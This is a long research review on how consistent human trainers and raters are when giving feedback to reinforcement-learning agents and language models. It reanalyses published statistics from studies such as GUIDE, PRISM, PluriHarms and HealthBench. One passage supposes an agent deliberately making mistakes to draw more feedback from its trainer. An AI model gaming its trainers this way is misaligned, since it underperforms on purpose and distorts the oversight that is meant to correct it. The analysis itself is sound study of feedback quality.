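In *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 between people's rank on the tests and their agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001. A correlation can't be greater than 1, so this number is either a misprint or a different statistic, such as the slope of a fitted line. If the p-value is right, the correlation for 50 people would be about 0.45, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.65.

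A correlation of 0.45 means that test scores account for about 20% of the variation in the agents' performance. The test is therefore useful for choosing a large group of trainers, but it predicts any one person's results poorly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a trainer picked at random from the top 15 would train a worse agent than one picked from the other 35 almost three times in ten.

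The links with particular tests are less certain. In *CREW*, Zhang and colleagues removed outliers and dropped the maze test because the remaining people all did equally well on it. They then compared five test scores and an overall score with three game scores and a total, which makes 24 comparisons. With a 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if no link existed. The researchers report at least seven, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the seven overlap heavily, since each involves either Find Treasure or the total score, which includes that game. An eighth link, between fast reflexes and hide-and-seek, is significant according to the main text but not according to the chart's caption. The researchers draw no general conclusion from these early results.

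The true link could be stronger than 0.45, because both measurements are noisy. Each test had only six rounds, and someone guessing would average two correct answers out of six on each of the three multiple-choice tests. In *CREW*, each person trained only one agent per game, so a good trainer could have had a poor result by chance.

It is also unclear what the tests measure. Regular gamers might do better both at timed puzzles and at following a fast game. People who concentrate on the tests may also concentrate more on the training. Neither paper reports trainers' error rates, so high scorers' feedback could have been more accurate, better timed or both.

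A trainer's reaction time could matter because the *GUIDE* program assumes that everyone's feedback arrives two seconds late in bowling and one second late in the other games. The researchers chose these delays after trying the system themselves. A trainer who judged every move correctly but took a second and a half to react in hide-and-seek would look like a poor trainer, because the program would apply her scores to later moves than the ones she meant.

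### Similar behaviour, different scores

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined how consistently the 50 trainers had scored their agents. Each score applied to a short stretch of play consisting of three consecutive images and the agent's moves. The researchers used an image-recognition program to place similar stretches close together on a map. For one trainer, they picked eight stretches from each game and found each one's closest match at least 100 time steps (roughly 50 seconds) away. The matched stretches looked nearly identical, but the trainer had given them very different scores. Maps for the other trainers suggested that most were also inconsistent, though less obviously in bowling.

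Ji and Chen judged people's inconsistency by eye and give no figure for it. Some of the differences may have been deliberate. A trainer might praise an agent for wandering around the maze at first and later expect it to head for the treasure, like the crowd workers who rewarded a dog's detour only when it was an improvement. Three images also can't show whether the agent is entering a corridor for the first time or has just turned back for no reason.

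Whatever the cause, a program that learns to predict raw scores will receive conflicting examples. To avoid this, Ji and Chen compare only scores that the trainer gave within a few seconds of each other, when her standard has probably not changed. Their program turns ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, into 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RLHF.

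Suppose a trainer scores her agent from −1 to +1. Early in the session, she gives +0.5 for exploring a new corridor and +0.2 for standing still. Later she expects more, and gives +0.1 for exploring and −0.3 for standing still. By raw score, standing still early on ranks above exploring later. If the program compares only scores from the same few seconds, exploring ranks higher both times.

### Pooling good and poor trainers

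Comparisons correct for a trainer's changing standards, but not for careless scoring. Ji and Chen therefore added a second version, in which the reward models of all 50 trainers vote on every comparison. A vote for the first stretch counts as 1, a vote for the second as 0 and a tie as 0.5. If 30 models favour the first stretch, 10 favour the second and 10 rate them equally, the average is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. The program fits a final reward model to these averages.

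Ji and Chen tested both versions on agents that had already had a live session with a trainer. The agents then trained without anybody watching, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. With the top 15 trainers, learning from each person's comparisons worked better than predicting raw scores in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse in Find Treasure. Voting gave the best results in every game for both groups, and in Find Treasure and hide-and-seek it also beat the rewards that experts had designed. The results are shown as curves averaged over five runs, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

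How the votes were combined also mattered. A plain majority vote, which treats 26 votes out of 50 the same as 50 out of 50, did worse than the average. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons did well in bowling but worse than voting in the two maze games.

When trainers' judgments were pooled by vote, agents did about as well with all 50 people as with only the 15 who had the highest test scores, so choosing trainers by score brought little benefit. The table shows how much each group contributed to the winning side of the votes.

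| Trainers by test score | Share of trainers | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

Find Treasure had the clearest link between test scores and agents, yet the bottom 15 scorers were on the winning side as often as the top 15. Perhaps low scorers wanted the same behaviour from the agent as high scorers, but their feedback was noisier or badly timed. We would also see nearly equal shares if most votes were close, because everyone would then be on the winning side about half the time.

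### Technical knowledge and age

The 50 trainers knew nothing about the algorithms beforehand, so their results can't show whether technical knowledge helps. Knox and Stone's early Tetris experiments included trainers without a computer science background, and crowd workers have trained many virtual dogs. These studies show that people without technical knowledge can train an agent, but not that they do it as well as people who have that knowledge.

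There are reasons to expect experts to be better trainers. The co-author who trained the TurtleBot, for example, used his knowledge of the program well. But experts also create reward loops by accident, so knowing the theory doesn't prevent every mistake.

Kharyal and colleagues' study, in which eight people rated clips of simulated robots, has the opposite limitation. Seven had a background in computing or AI, including three who specialised in reinforcement learning. Everyone received written guidance on good and bad behaviour, could replay clips and could skip any they were unsure about. Even so, they used their scales very differently, and some put only a single clip in one of their grades. A shared technical background evidently doesn't lead people to rate the same way. With only one person from outside computing, the study can't show whether experts' ratings are more useful.

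The learning program strongly affected how useful the ratings were. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained with Kharyal and colleagues' program earned an average of 1,410 points (standard deviation 239) under the task's reward. Agents trained with an older program, using the same participants' ratings, averaged 724 (standard deviation 364). The gap between the averages was about two to three times the standard deviation for either program.

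There is even less evidence about age. The museum visitors who trained a video-game character were aged 6 to 72, but that range doesn't show which of them trained it best. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, seven people were 30 or younger and one was over 60. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their trainers by age. Older trainers might do worse in fast games because they react more slowly, but they might judge just as well when they have time. To find out, researchers would need to compare age groups in both slow and fast games.

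### More feedback is not always better

Motivated trainers may give more feedback, more accurate feedback, or both. The agent benefits only if the feedback contains useful information and arrives when the agent can use it.

In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues give an example in which more feedback did not produce a better agent. They asked 30 crowd workers to train a virtual dog to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" in a simple simulated house. Each worker trained dogs on three commands, then repeated the commands with new dogs that moved differently. The researchers varied the size of the dogs' steps and the pause between steps.

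| Dog's movement | Commands learned | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fast steps | 77.8% | 112 |
| Large, fast steps | 91.1% | 104 |
| Small, slow steps | 91.1% | 64 |
| Large, slow steps | 93.3% | 72 |

Workers tended to give more feedback per move to the dog that took small, fast steps, yet it learned the fewest commands. Peng and colleagues suggest that the feedback came too quickly for the program. If a worker punished the dog twice in a row, it could return to its old plan even if both punishments were correct. The dog planned a new move after the first punishment, and the second arrived before it had made that move, so the program could count the second against the new plan.

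By contrast, workers held 37% fewer training sessions with slow dogs, possibly because the workers lost patience. The slow dogs still learned at least as many commands.

The evidence that speed affected learning is weak. The differences between the four kinds of dog were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The published percentages are also inconsistent, because the results by type of movement add up to 159 successes in 180 attempts and the results by command add up to 163. If the dog with small, fast steps had all four of the missing successes, it would have learned 87% of its commands, not far behind the others.

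An agent can slow down when it needs help. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues programmed a virtual dog to move slowly at first and speed up as it became more certain of what to do. Fredrickson, in *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks*, explains that the trainer could see from the slow movements that the dog was unsure, and so could guide it more clearly. According to GeekWire's *Virtual robot dog software*, this dog gave the best overall results for accuracy and training time. That ranking doesn't show how large the improvement was, or whether it came from more feedback, better judgments or better timing.

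An agent can also try to hold the trainer's attention. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Knox and colleagues that people give more feedback when the agent makes mistakes. An agent could exploit this by making some mistakes on purpose, but it would perform worse in the meantime, and it might learn nothing new from the extra feedback.

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2016), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, studied another approach, in which the agent's behaviour outside the task gives the trainer information, such as how uncertain the agent is or how well it is performing. These two displays give trainers different goals. A trainer can reduce the agent's uncertainty by responding more often, even if her responses are wrong, but to raise its performance she has to teach it something useful.

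### Differences within groups and between them

The 30 crowd workers who trained the dog in the house seem to have differed in skill. Twenty taught all six commands, four taught five, and six taught fewer than five. If everyone had had the same 90% chance of success on each command, the expected numbers would be about 16, 11 and three, so more workers than expected were in the top and bottom groups. But each worker had the same kind of dog for three commands in a row, so someone given the dog with small, fast steps could have failed several times because of the dog rather than a lack of skill.

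Differences between groups are clearest in how people give feedback. In the dog-and-rat studies, crowd workers responded to mistakes much more often than volunteers did. But the task can affect these habits more than the group does. Crowd workers were inactive in about 80% of sessions in the simulated house, compared with fewer than 1% in the rat task. Peng and colleagues think workers kept quiet in the house because the dog often did the right thing without help. Strategies were also less stable in the house, where 26 of the 30 workers changed theirs at least once, during a task or between tasks.

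We don't yet know whether skill varies more within groups or between them. The 50 adults at Duke differed enough for test scores to predict part of their agents' performance, but no other group took the tests or trained the same agents. The dog-and-rat studies compared groups, but their error rates are too uncertain to show which group was more accurate. Knowing that someone is a crowd worker or a dog trainer therefore helps somewhat in predicting when she will respond, but very little in predicting how well her agent will perform.

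## How consistent are the paid raters of language models?

In an early project to train a language model on human comparisons, paid raters chose the same summary as the researchers 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Later projects reported agreement ranging from modest to almost perfect, largely because they asked different questions, kept different ratings and calculated agreement differently. Few projects have tested whether raters repeat their own judgments, and the headline numbers in the largest analysis of this kind overstate how inconsistent raters are.

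### From freelancers to vendors' staff

The earliest projects hired freelancers for small tasks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found theirs through Scale, a data-labelling company. Scale mixed benchmark questions into the real work to estimate each person's reliability, and the researchers discarded the work of those who did badly. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but found it hard to tell how well a rater was doing from those scores.

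Later projects added more screening and supervision. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first of several public datasets from the chip company NVIDIA, about 200 contractors in the United States worked from detailed guidelines with examples, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. *HelpSteer2* (2024) involved about 1,000 raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA used specialists for science, programming and multilingual conversations. These conversations make up 54% of the dataset's 40,476 comparisons.

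Researchers who want a wide range of people still recruit them through online marketplaces. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 crowd workers talk with language models and score the replies. They recruited these workers from 75 countries through Prolific, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid Americans on Prolific $15 an hour to judge how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer various requests.

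Commercial developers publish much less about their raters. Lambert says a small vendor contract costs about $500,000 for six weeks of comparisons, and that developers must book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The published agreement figures therefore come mostly from research datasets, and the raters behind the best-known chatbots may be better or worse.

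Developers also communicate with raters through vendors. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote test conversations for IBM over about a year. IBM's own staff earned an hourly wage and talked to the researchers directly, while the vendor's workers were paid per task and heard from the researchers only through a representative. The staff wrote better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. Because neither group was comparing answers, the study is only indirect evidence about raters.

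### Agreement in the early projects

Raters in the 2019 project picked the best of several texts. Their choice matched a researcher's 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries, with a margin of error of 5 points. Both rates are lower than the 73% from the later project, but guessing among four texts, for example, would match only 25% of the time.

The 73% reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) has a margin of error of 3 points. Raters saw two summaries at a time, and the figure excludes ties. The researchers often disagreed among themselves too. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the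 time.

Raters in RLHF mostly compare similar answers, which are harder to judge. Lambert explains that developers want judgments on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because these judgments improve the model most. Two answers from one model tend to resemble each other, so raters can agree less often even if they are as careful as before.

On the comparisons that enough people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues found that one rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the raters had made independent errors, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. If raters and researchers had each been right about 83% of the time, again with independent errors, the figure would have been 78%. The second calculation fits better, which suggests that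 the researchers also made many mistakes. But it assumes that every comparison was equally hard and that raters and researchers shared no biases.

### Why recent figures cannot be ranked

The numbers from the 2025 and 2026 datasets measure different things, though they seem to show a great improvement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.890, with more than 0.8 in every subject area. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine people who rated a language model's answers.

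NVIDIA's figure is a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a gap of four grades counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers on a six-grade scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each uses all six grades equally often, but whenever one gives a 1 the other gives a 2, and vice versa. They swap 3 with 4 and 5 with 6 in the same way. They never give the same grade, and they prefer opposite answers on the third of pairs where one gives a 3 and the other a 4. Their weighted kappa is still 0.83. So a weighted kappa above 0.8 is compatible with 67% agreement about which answer is better, which is less than Stiennon and colleagues found.

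Correlation is an even looser measure of agreement. A rater who always scores one point lower than her colleague has a perfect correlation with him. Correlations also rise when the answers range from excellent to terrible, because raters can easily tell those apart.

Developers can also raise agreement by choosing which ratings to keep. In *HelpSteer2*, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the raters' first scores to 0.706 after several measures to improve quality, which included collecting up to five ratings for each answer and keeping the three that agreed most. Selecting ratings this way can produce agreement even among raters who choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one. The effect is weaker when raters use five grades instead of two, and some of the increase probably reflects better work,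 but the final kappa doesn't show how often two new raters would agree.

### Does disagreement come from the answers or the question?

If some pairs of answers are too close to rank, people should disagree about the same pairs however the question is worded. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 conversations from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each conversation ended with two possible replies.

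The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science, who had an hour of training. In one task, they scored each reply separately for "quality" from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies together and said which was better, if either, and whether the difference was small or large. Two students judged each conversation, and the same students did both tasks at different times. The researchers kept the instructions vague to leave room for personal interpretation.

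To compare the tasks, they treated the higher-scoring reply as the one the student preferred. The table shows how often two verdicts on the same conversation matched, and how often they favoured opposite replies. In the remaining cases, one verdict was a tie.

| Verdicts compared | Same | Opposite | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, separate scores | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct choice | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
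| One student, separate scores and direct choice | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Asking for a direct choice, which developers usually prefer, did not clearly improve agreement. More surprisingly, students who answered the question in two forms agreed with themselves hardly more often than with someone else (last row).

Students also disagreed about mostly different conversations in the two tasks. Their scores differed sharply in about 10% of cases and their preferences in 13%, but the overlap between these two groups of cases was only 0.25, where 1 means identical groups. Unrelated groups of this size would overlap by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so a few conversations may have been hard to judge in both tasks, but most were not.

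Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and direct choices measure different things. The study can't establish this, because no student did the same task twice. If students had repeated the scoring task and matched themselves only 60% of the time, their own inconsistency, not the change of format, would explain the disagreement between their scores and choices. The students also weren't paid raters, and more precise instructions might have made them more consistent.

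After the researchers removed the conversations with the sharpest disagreements, agreement between two students' preferences rose from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.64. They take this as support for the quality of the data, but removing disagreements always raises agreement.

### Does the same person give the same judgment twice?

Asking raters the same question more than once is the only way to tell whether they have unusual standards or inconsistent ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They repeated their "slightly better" choices so unreliably that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

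*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes steadier raters, who scored the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale and later rescored some pairs with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. A random guess would be that close only about half the time. Yet the raters agreed only modestly with each other: Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each rater apparently had a fairly stable idea of what "similar meaning" meant, but their ideas differed.

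Most RLHF datasets never show a rater the same item twice. For *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore used software to find pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored within PRISM or PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

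One PRISM participant scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The participant had typed "Hello", and the model had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many pairs with identical replies received similar scores, so readers can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves about the same text.

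Participants may have seen some of the identical replies on the same occasion. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which expressed happiness at having provided "useful tips on better investing your money". Few people would have that exact exchange twice. *PRISM-X* suggests a simpler explanation. After the first turn of a conversation, participants scored two replies from the same model, which could occasionally have produced the same text twice. If so, this participant may have seen the identical replies together and scored them differently because she thought she had to pick one. Her scores would still be poor training data, but they wouldn't show that her opinion changed over time.

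### Having no opinion, forming one and misreading the task

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 of the PRISM cases by likely cause. Within each case, the prompt, reply and model were the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average.

They attribute 25 cases to non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but respond because somebody asked. The term comes from research on political surveys. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. The "Hello" scores are an example, since it is hard to think of a preference that would explain giving this greeting 10 points one time and 100 another.

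Another 14 cases were constructed preferences, opinions that people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. When someone asked whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model, the chatbot said it had no strong opinion. The same person scored this reply twice, at 87 and 54. She may have noticed its balance one time and its evasiveness the other. Such scores contain some information, because both considerations are real, but they depend on which one came to mind.

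In four cases, the rater seems to have misread the task or not read the reply. For instance, one model repeated a question about the end of the world instead of answering it, and the same rater scored this reply 1 one time and 47 another. In the last case, the scores differed because the rater's opinion had not settled. The rater gave 63 and 85 to a chatbot's reply that agreed with a political statement.

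Each problem calls for a different response. A score from someone with no opinion is useless for training. A developer could still use a constructed preference if it leans reliably one way, such as when a person would choose answer A in 75% of the situations in which she might see it. If people misread the task, the developer should fix the instructions or the form.

However, nobody can observe these causes directly. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred them mostly from the content of the exchange, by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, which was almost inevitable given the method. But the person who scored "Hello" might equally have been clicking without looking. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable opinion can look the same in the data.

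Repeated questions also can't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

### Does the typical PRISM rater contradict herself half the time?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of her similar pairs. This figure and the 20% for all pairs together can both be true if a few consistent people supply most of the pairs. Suppose one rater has 40 pairs and is inconsistent on five, while each of four others has two pairs and is inconsistent on one. The median rater is inconsistent on half of her pairs, but the overall rate is only 9 out of 48, or 19%.

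That is probably not the explanation. The paper's appendix mentions that, in earlier drafts, 26.55% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If that figure refers to the same 683 pairs, almost three-quarters of the raters had none, so the median would be zero.

The 56.4% figure more likely comes from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues used to check their results. In that pool, 54.9% of the pairs were inconsistent. They do not explain how similar the replies in a pair had to be. PRISM contains 68,371 scored replies to 27,172 messages, so a pool that matched only the prompts would include many different replies to the same message. Giving a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 would then count as a contradiction, although raters should score them differently. Until the researchers clarify this, the 56.4% is weak evidence that the typical rater is unreliable.

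### When the wording changes but the request does not

Participants in PluriHarms scored 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100, and nobody scored the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore compared seven pairs of similar requests. They judged only three of the pairs equivalent and thought one request was more harmful in each of the other four. In one of those four, the first request asked what phrases would win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asked the same about teenagers.

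The count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes every pair whose scores differed by 15 points or more, even when the rater correctly gave the worse request the higher score. The detailed results suggest that this happened in about 106 of the 240. The equivalent pairs are a fairer test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

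| Subject of the two equivalent requests | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first contained the phrase "ignoring alarms", and the second was about maximising power and suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows how reactors work would recognise both as dangerous, but a crowd worker without that knowledge might take the second for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how common the problem is.

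Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people with two pairs of reworded requests. They report that two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. But the average changes they report for the two pairs are too large for two people to have caused, so this survey adds little.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The paper's strongest claim is that less consistent raters tend to give lower harm scores. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

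This analysis used a different measure of inconsistency from the paired requests. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept the labels on which all three agreed. They then calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by how much they varied across random groups of her ratings of the same size:

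inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random groups

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters' ratios averaged below 1.

This ratio can mislead because requests on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests at every level from innocent to clearly harmful. Suppose a theme has five requests of increasing severity, and each of two raters' scores has a variance of 1,000 in random groups. One rater scores the five requests 95, 95, 100, 100 and 95. Her variance within the theme is 6, so her ratio is 0.006 and she looks extremely consistent. The other scores them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. His variance is 1,170, so his ratio is 1.17 and he looks worse than random, even though his scores rise with the severity of the requests.

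This could produce the link with leniency even if no rater was careless. A person who rates every request in a theme close to 100 will have a high average and a low ratio. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect the difference between people who condemn whole subjects and people who judge each request.

Filtering out the less consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 11% of requests, not 18.6% as claimed. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 requests and took the majority verdict on whether the request's harm score was above 50. The verdict differed from the full group's on 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts.

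There would probably be fewer changes in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues picked the requests so that 64% came from the middle of the range, where a small shift can move a score past 50. Two randomly chosen sets of five raters will also sometimes disagree, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how often this happened within a single group. Even if the more consistent raters are stricter, their ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

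Age, sex, education, politics and several psychological measures had small effects on raters' inconsistency, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that these traits left unexplained, while lasting differences between people accounted for only 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers can't identify unreliable raters from their backgrounds. They may be right, but the large effect of the themes could also mean that the ratio partly measures which requests each theme happened to contain.

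### Does the noise average out?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that using many raters does not make all contradictions cancel out, contrary to what many developers assume, because some errors depend on wording or content and push everyone's judgments in the same direction. They add that a more elaborate statistical model of raters' errors would not solve this, because it would treat a person with no opinion as someone with a weak one.

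The equivalent requests in PluriHarms show that both sides can be right. Many people changed their scores when the app request was reworded, but the averages were only one point apart, so the errors nearly cancelled out. With the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters would not have fixed that.

For the same reason, an average can be stable and still be wrong. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97. Large groups can reach this level even if individuals are unreliable. If single judgments had a reliability of only 0.2, averaging about 130 of them in each half would be enough. But a bias shared by most people, such as responding to an irrelevant word, would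 affect both halves and so would not lower their agreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the contradictions, because they persisted among raters who had passed attention checks and scored the obvious cases sensibly. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues removed eight people who failed a check. The rest rated clearly harmful requests 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so they evidently weren't clicking at random throughout. But there were only three checks among 150 requests, and the typical participant finished the requests and 60 survey questions in 65 minutes. Someone could pass all three checks and still misread a technical request late in the session.

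None of this shows how much the contradictions harm a language model. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would help.

### Are better reasoners more consistent?

Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of Houston, found much larger differences between people than Ghafouri and colleagues did. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they gave ten people with university degrees a 20-question reasoning test. The participants then judged whether GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had answered 25 other reasoning questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again. People who scored well on the test repeated 92% of their judgments, compared with 45% for those who scored poorly. The high scorers disagreed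 with an expert on 8% of answers, and the low scorers on 34%.

These figures are too uncertain to apply to raters in general. With ten participants, one or two unusual people could produce most of the gap, and the expert was a single doctoral student. The paper also describes the groups inconsistently, as people with high and low test scores in one place and as legal experts and members of the general public in another. The 45% is also oddly low. Someone who judged each answer by tossing a coin would repeat her judgment 50% of the time, and people who were right about two-thirds of the time should have been more consistent than that.

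The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Alsagheer and colleagues used questions with right answers and selected people with a test of the same skill, so it is unsurprising that high scorers did better. Ghafouri and colleagues studied judgments about harm and did not measure reasoning ability. Someone who can always spot a faulty argument may still be unsure how to score a greeting.

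## How do experts, everyday users and different communities differ as judges?

Experts notice things in a language model's answers that laypeople miss, but physicians judging the same medical answer reach opposite verdicts more than a fifth of the time. Everyday users know whether an answer pleased them, which is a poor guide to whether it was right. Members of a community may understand words that outsiders misread. Disagreements between these groups can come from errors, gaps in knowledge or differences in values.

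### Trained and untrained judges of emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked counsellors in training and laypeople to judge the same replies to Reddit posts by people in distress. GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI, had written three replies to each post: one without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist.

The raters looked for three behaviours in the replies: soothing the writer, offering another way of seeing the situation ("reframing"), and endorsing the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can do harm when that view is wrong. For example, a warm reply might agree that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite, although the writer has no evidence of it.

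The experts were two people from a university counselling programme, who judged 60 replies. The lay raters were 94 American adults, and about three of them judged each reply. The table shows how often the lay majority matched the experts when the two experts agreed.

| Behaviour | Lay raters saw it when both experts did | Lay raters ruled it out when both experts did | Weighted kappa between the two experts |
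|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that laypeople often overlook endorsement, which is probably true. But the 60% is 18 of only 30 instances, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%, so lay raters may be no worse at spotting endorsement than reframing. The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. The average lay rating of endorsement matched the average expert rating about as well as one expert matched the other (a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.40), although averaging makes the first comparison easier. Individual lay raters were much less reliable, and their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect.

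The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version without instructions 2.73. Chi and colleagues argue that such ratings hide the difference between a reply that reinforces a belief and one that questions it. These averages are weak evidence for that, because the friend endorsed the writer's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Even if each endorsement lowered a reply's score by a full point, the friend's average would fall only 0.13 further than the therapist's. Endorsement isn't always a fault either, since some of the writers may really have been treated badly.

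Laypeople and experts may also differ because they answer different questions. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines advice for people whose abusers use technology to monitor or harass them. It reports no significant difference between participants' ratings of the replies that experts called perfect and their ratings of the others. But the participants rated how confident they felt about the advice and how difficult it was to follow. Unsafe advice can sound as clear and confident as safe advice, so a layperson could answer both questions honestly without noticing the danger.

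### How often do physicians disagree?

For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of language models' medical answers, physicians each read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met a written criterion, such as whether it asked for information it needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians.

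Physicians judged whether each answer met a given criterion, with exactly two physicians judging in 94% of cases. They disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so the physicians' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36.

HealthBench put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, depending on the topic. These figures are probably lower because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones. On the same measure, GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

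Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few unusually strict or lenient physicians caused the disagreement. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Physicians who judged cases in their own specialty did not agree more, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged.

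The criteria explained another 15.8% of the variation, which left about 82% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to how individual physicians respond to particular cases, but it also includes real differences between answers. If both physicians say that one answer mentions a drug's side effects and that another doesn't, the verdicts vary even though the physicians agree.

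In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most when the person asking had left out information. Other physicians sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical science has no clear answer | 13.4% |
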